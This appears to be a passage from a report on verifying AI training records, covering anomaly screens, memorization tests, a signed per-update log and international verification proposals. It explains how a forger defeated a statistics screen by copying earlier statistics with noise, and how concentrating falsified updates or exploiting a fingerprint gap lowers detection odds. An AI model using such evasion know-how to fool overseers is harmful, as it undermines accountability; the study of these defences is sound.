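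### Statistics that the trainer reports itself

*SciCheck* also has a screening test that does not use checkpoints. The trainer reports statistics for every training step, such as the loss and the sizes of the gradient and weights. The verifier uses an anomaly detector to compare these with statistics from its own reference run.

The forger defeated this screen by copying statistics from the last genuine pass through the data and adding a little noise. The researchers tried three detectors. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest run, each detector gave the fabricated one a higher anomaly score at most 56% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The detectors could recognize some other kinds of cheating. For two of the three kinds of models, one detector almost always gave higher scores to runs with deliberately mislabeled data than to honest runs.

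These detectors relied on numbers supplied by the trainer and did not measure memorization. A verifier who runs a memorization test computes the losses from the checkpoints, so the trainer can fool the test only by producing weights that have memorized the reported data. In this experiment, the repeated checkpoints would have given a memorization delta of exactly zero for every data point, so the fabricated segments would have failed the order test. But *SciCheck* did not test forgers who design their checkpoints to pass verification, and they would be harder to catch with a memorization test.

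The screen also takes a lot of computing time. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as repeating the training once, mostly because the verifier had to train the reference model. Retraining the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. The protocol of Choi and colleagues does not need a reference run, because the verifier takes its baselines from the record and the segments it retrains.

### Recording every update during training

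The update log of Liu and Sharma, which they call a training witness, provides a different kind of evidence. At each update, their software does the following:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that methods such as AdamW keep), along with a hash of the data batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
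3. It computes a random-looking number from these entries and the previous record, which decides whether to check the update.
4. If so, it repeats the update on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can alter the record later without breaking the chain.

In the experiments, the software repeated about 1% of the updates. The trainer's computers repeat them during training, so the verifier only has to check the finished record. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

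This approach can expose undisclosed data because it checks how the weights changed rather than whether the model has memorized particular texts. Liu and Sharma tested the system on data that a trainer had added, removed or exchanged. It detected these changes almost every time when they involved enough data to influence a model, as judged by earlier research. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' statistical method did not reliably detect added data, but that result does not show how well their protocol works with retraining.

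Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, which gave the software many chances to find it. If the recipe trainer put all its pages on explosives into five updates, the probability that the software would repeat at least one of them would be only 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The probability would reach 95% only if the trainer falsified 299 updates. The arithmetic is the same as for random retraining, but a run has many more updates than segments.

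The fingerprint of the weights also misses some changes, because it combines each row of a weight matrix into a smaller set of numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that any change it misses must alter more than a few weights. If the fingerprint reduces a row of 1,000 weights to ten numbers, for example, the change must alter at least 11 weights in that row. The software also compares one randomly chosen weight each time it repeats an update, but if only 11 weights were altered, it would usually pick an unchanged one. The guaranteed detection rate against a trainer who exploits this gap can therefore be very low. However, when the researchers tried to modify a finished model without changing its fingerprint, the fingerprint revealed every attempt they report.

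The system needs more cooperation from the trainer than memorization tests do, because the trainer has to build the software into its training program. The verifier also has to trust that the trainer cannot tamper with the software. Liu and Sharma protect the signing component by disguising its code, and assume that the trainer cannot copy or modify it. They describe the protection for the surrounding Python code as best-effort. A more secure version would use a cryptographic proof that the component ran correctly.

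The verifier also needs the full starting weights and optimizer state. Liu and Sharma allow training to start from an existing model, so the system does not show whether someone had already trained that model on forbidden data. For models trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed rule could close this gap.

### Access, hardware and confidentiality

To retrain from a checkpoint, a verifier needs the optimizer state as well as the data and weights. Choi and colleagues define checkpoints as copies of the weights, but restarting AdamW without its running averages gives different results. *SciCheck* and *OVIG* therefore save the optimizer state too. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, so saving them triples the size of a checkpoint, from about 0.5 to 1.5 gigabytes for GPT-2 at four bytes per number.

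The verifier also needs hardware similar enough to the trainer's to keep the reproduction error of honest segments small. The hardware can differ more for the memorization tests, because tiny rounding differences hardly affect average losses.

A company could keep its data, code and weights confidential by using a trusted computing cluster, as Shavit proposes. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could disclose only hashes at first, then supply the full files on the cluster during verification, where the verifier can confirm that they match the hashes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the verifier also needs hardware and software that nobody has compromised.

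Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for such trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) presents fine-tuning with small adapters as a natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed and only the adapter changes. It also describes proofs that a checkpoint reaches a claimed objective value on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation these proofs require does not depend on how long the training took. Since memorization tests use only losses, such proofs might one day let a verifier run the tests without seeing the weights.

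The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the seed rule requires data that exists before training. The same problem arises when several models train together and produce data for each other. A verifier could still retrain a segment if the trainer had saved the generated data, but would have no committed order to test. This gap is significant because developers now often use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text.

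### Proposals for international agreements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how feasible the parts of such a system are and how long they would take to develop.

| Component | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of detailed training records | High | Under 1 year |
| Starting weights that a verifier can reproduce from a seed | High | Under 1 year |
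| Retraining parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a record is true, including memorization tests | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Data center that all parties trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

It adds that the proofs' "robustness to adversaries is unclear" and that it may be impossible to show that a record is the only feasible one. A trusted data center might require new AI chips. With enough political will, governments could start sooner with simpler measures, such as on-site staff with limited outside contact and strict limits on what information can leave the building.

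*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists re-running parts of programs as one way to check how much computation a declared project used. It proposes that inspectors interview employees, who could compare the developer's declarations with what they know. This could help reveal undisclosed data, since an engineer who worked on a training run may know about material missing from the record.

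Both reports are research proposals. No research paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a regulator or AI company using memorization tests to check a real training record, or to cite an official recommendation to do so.
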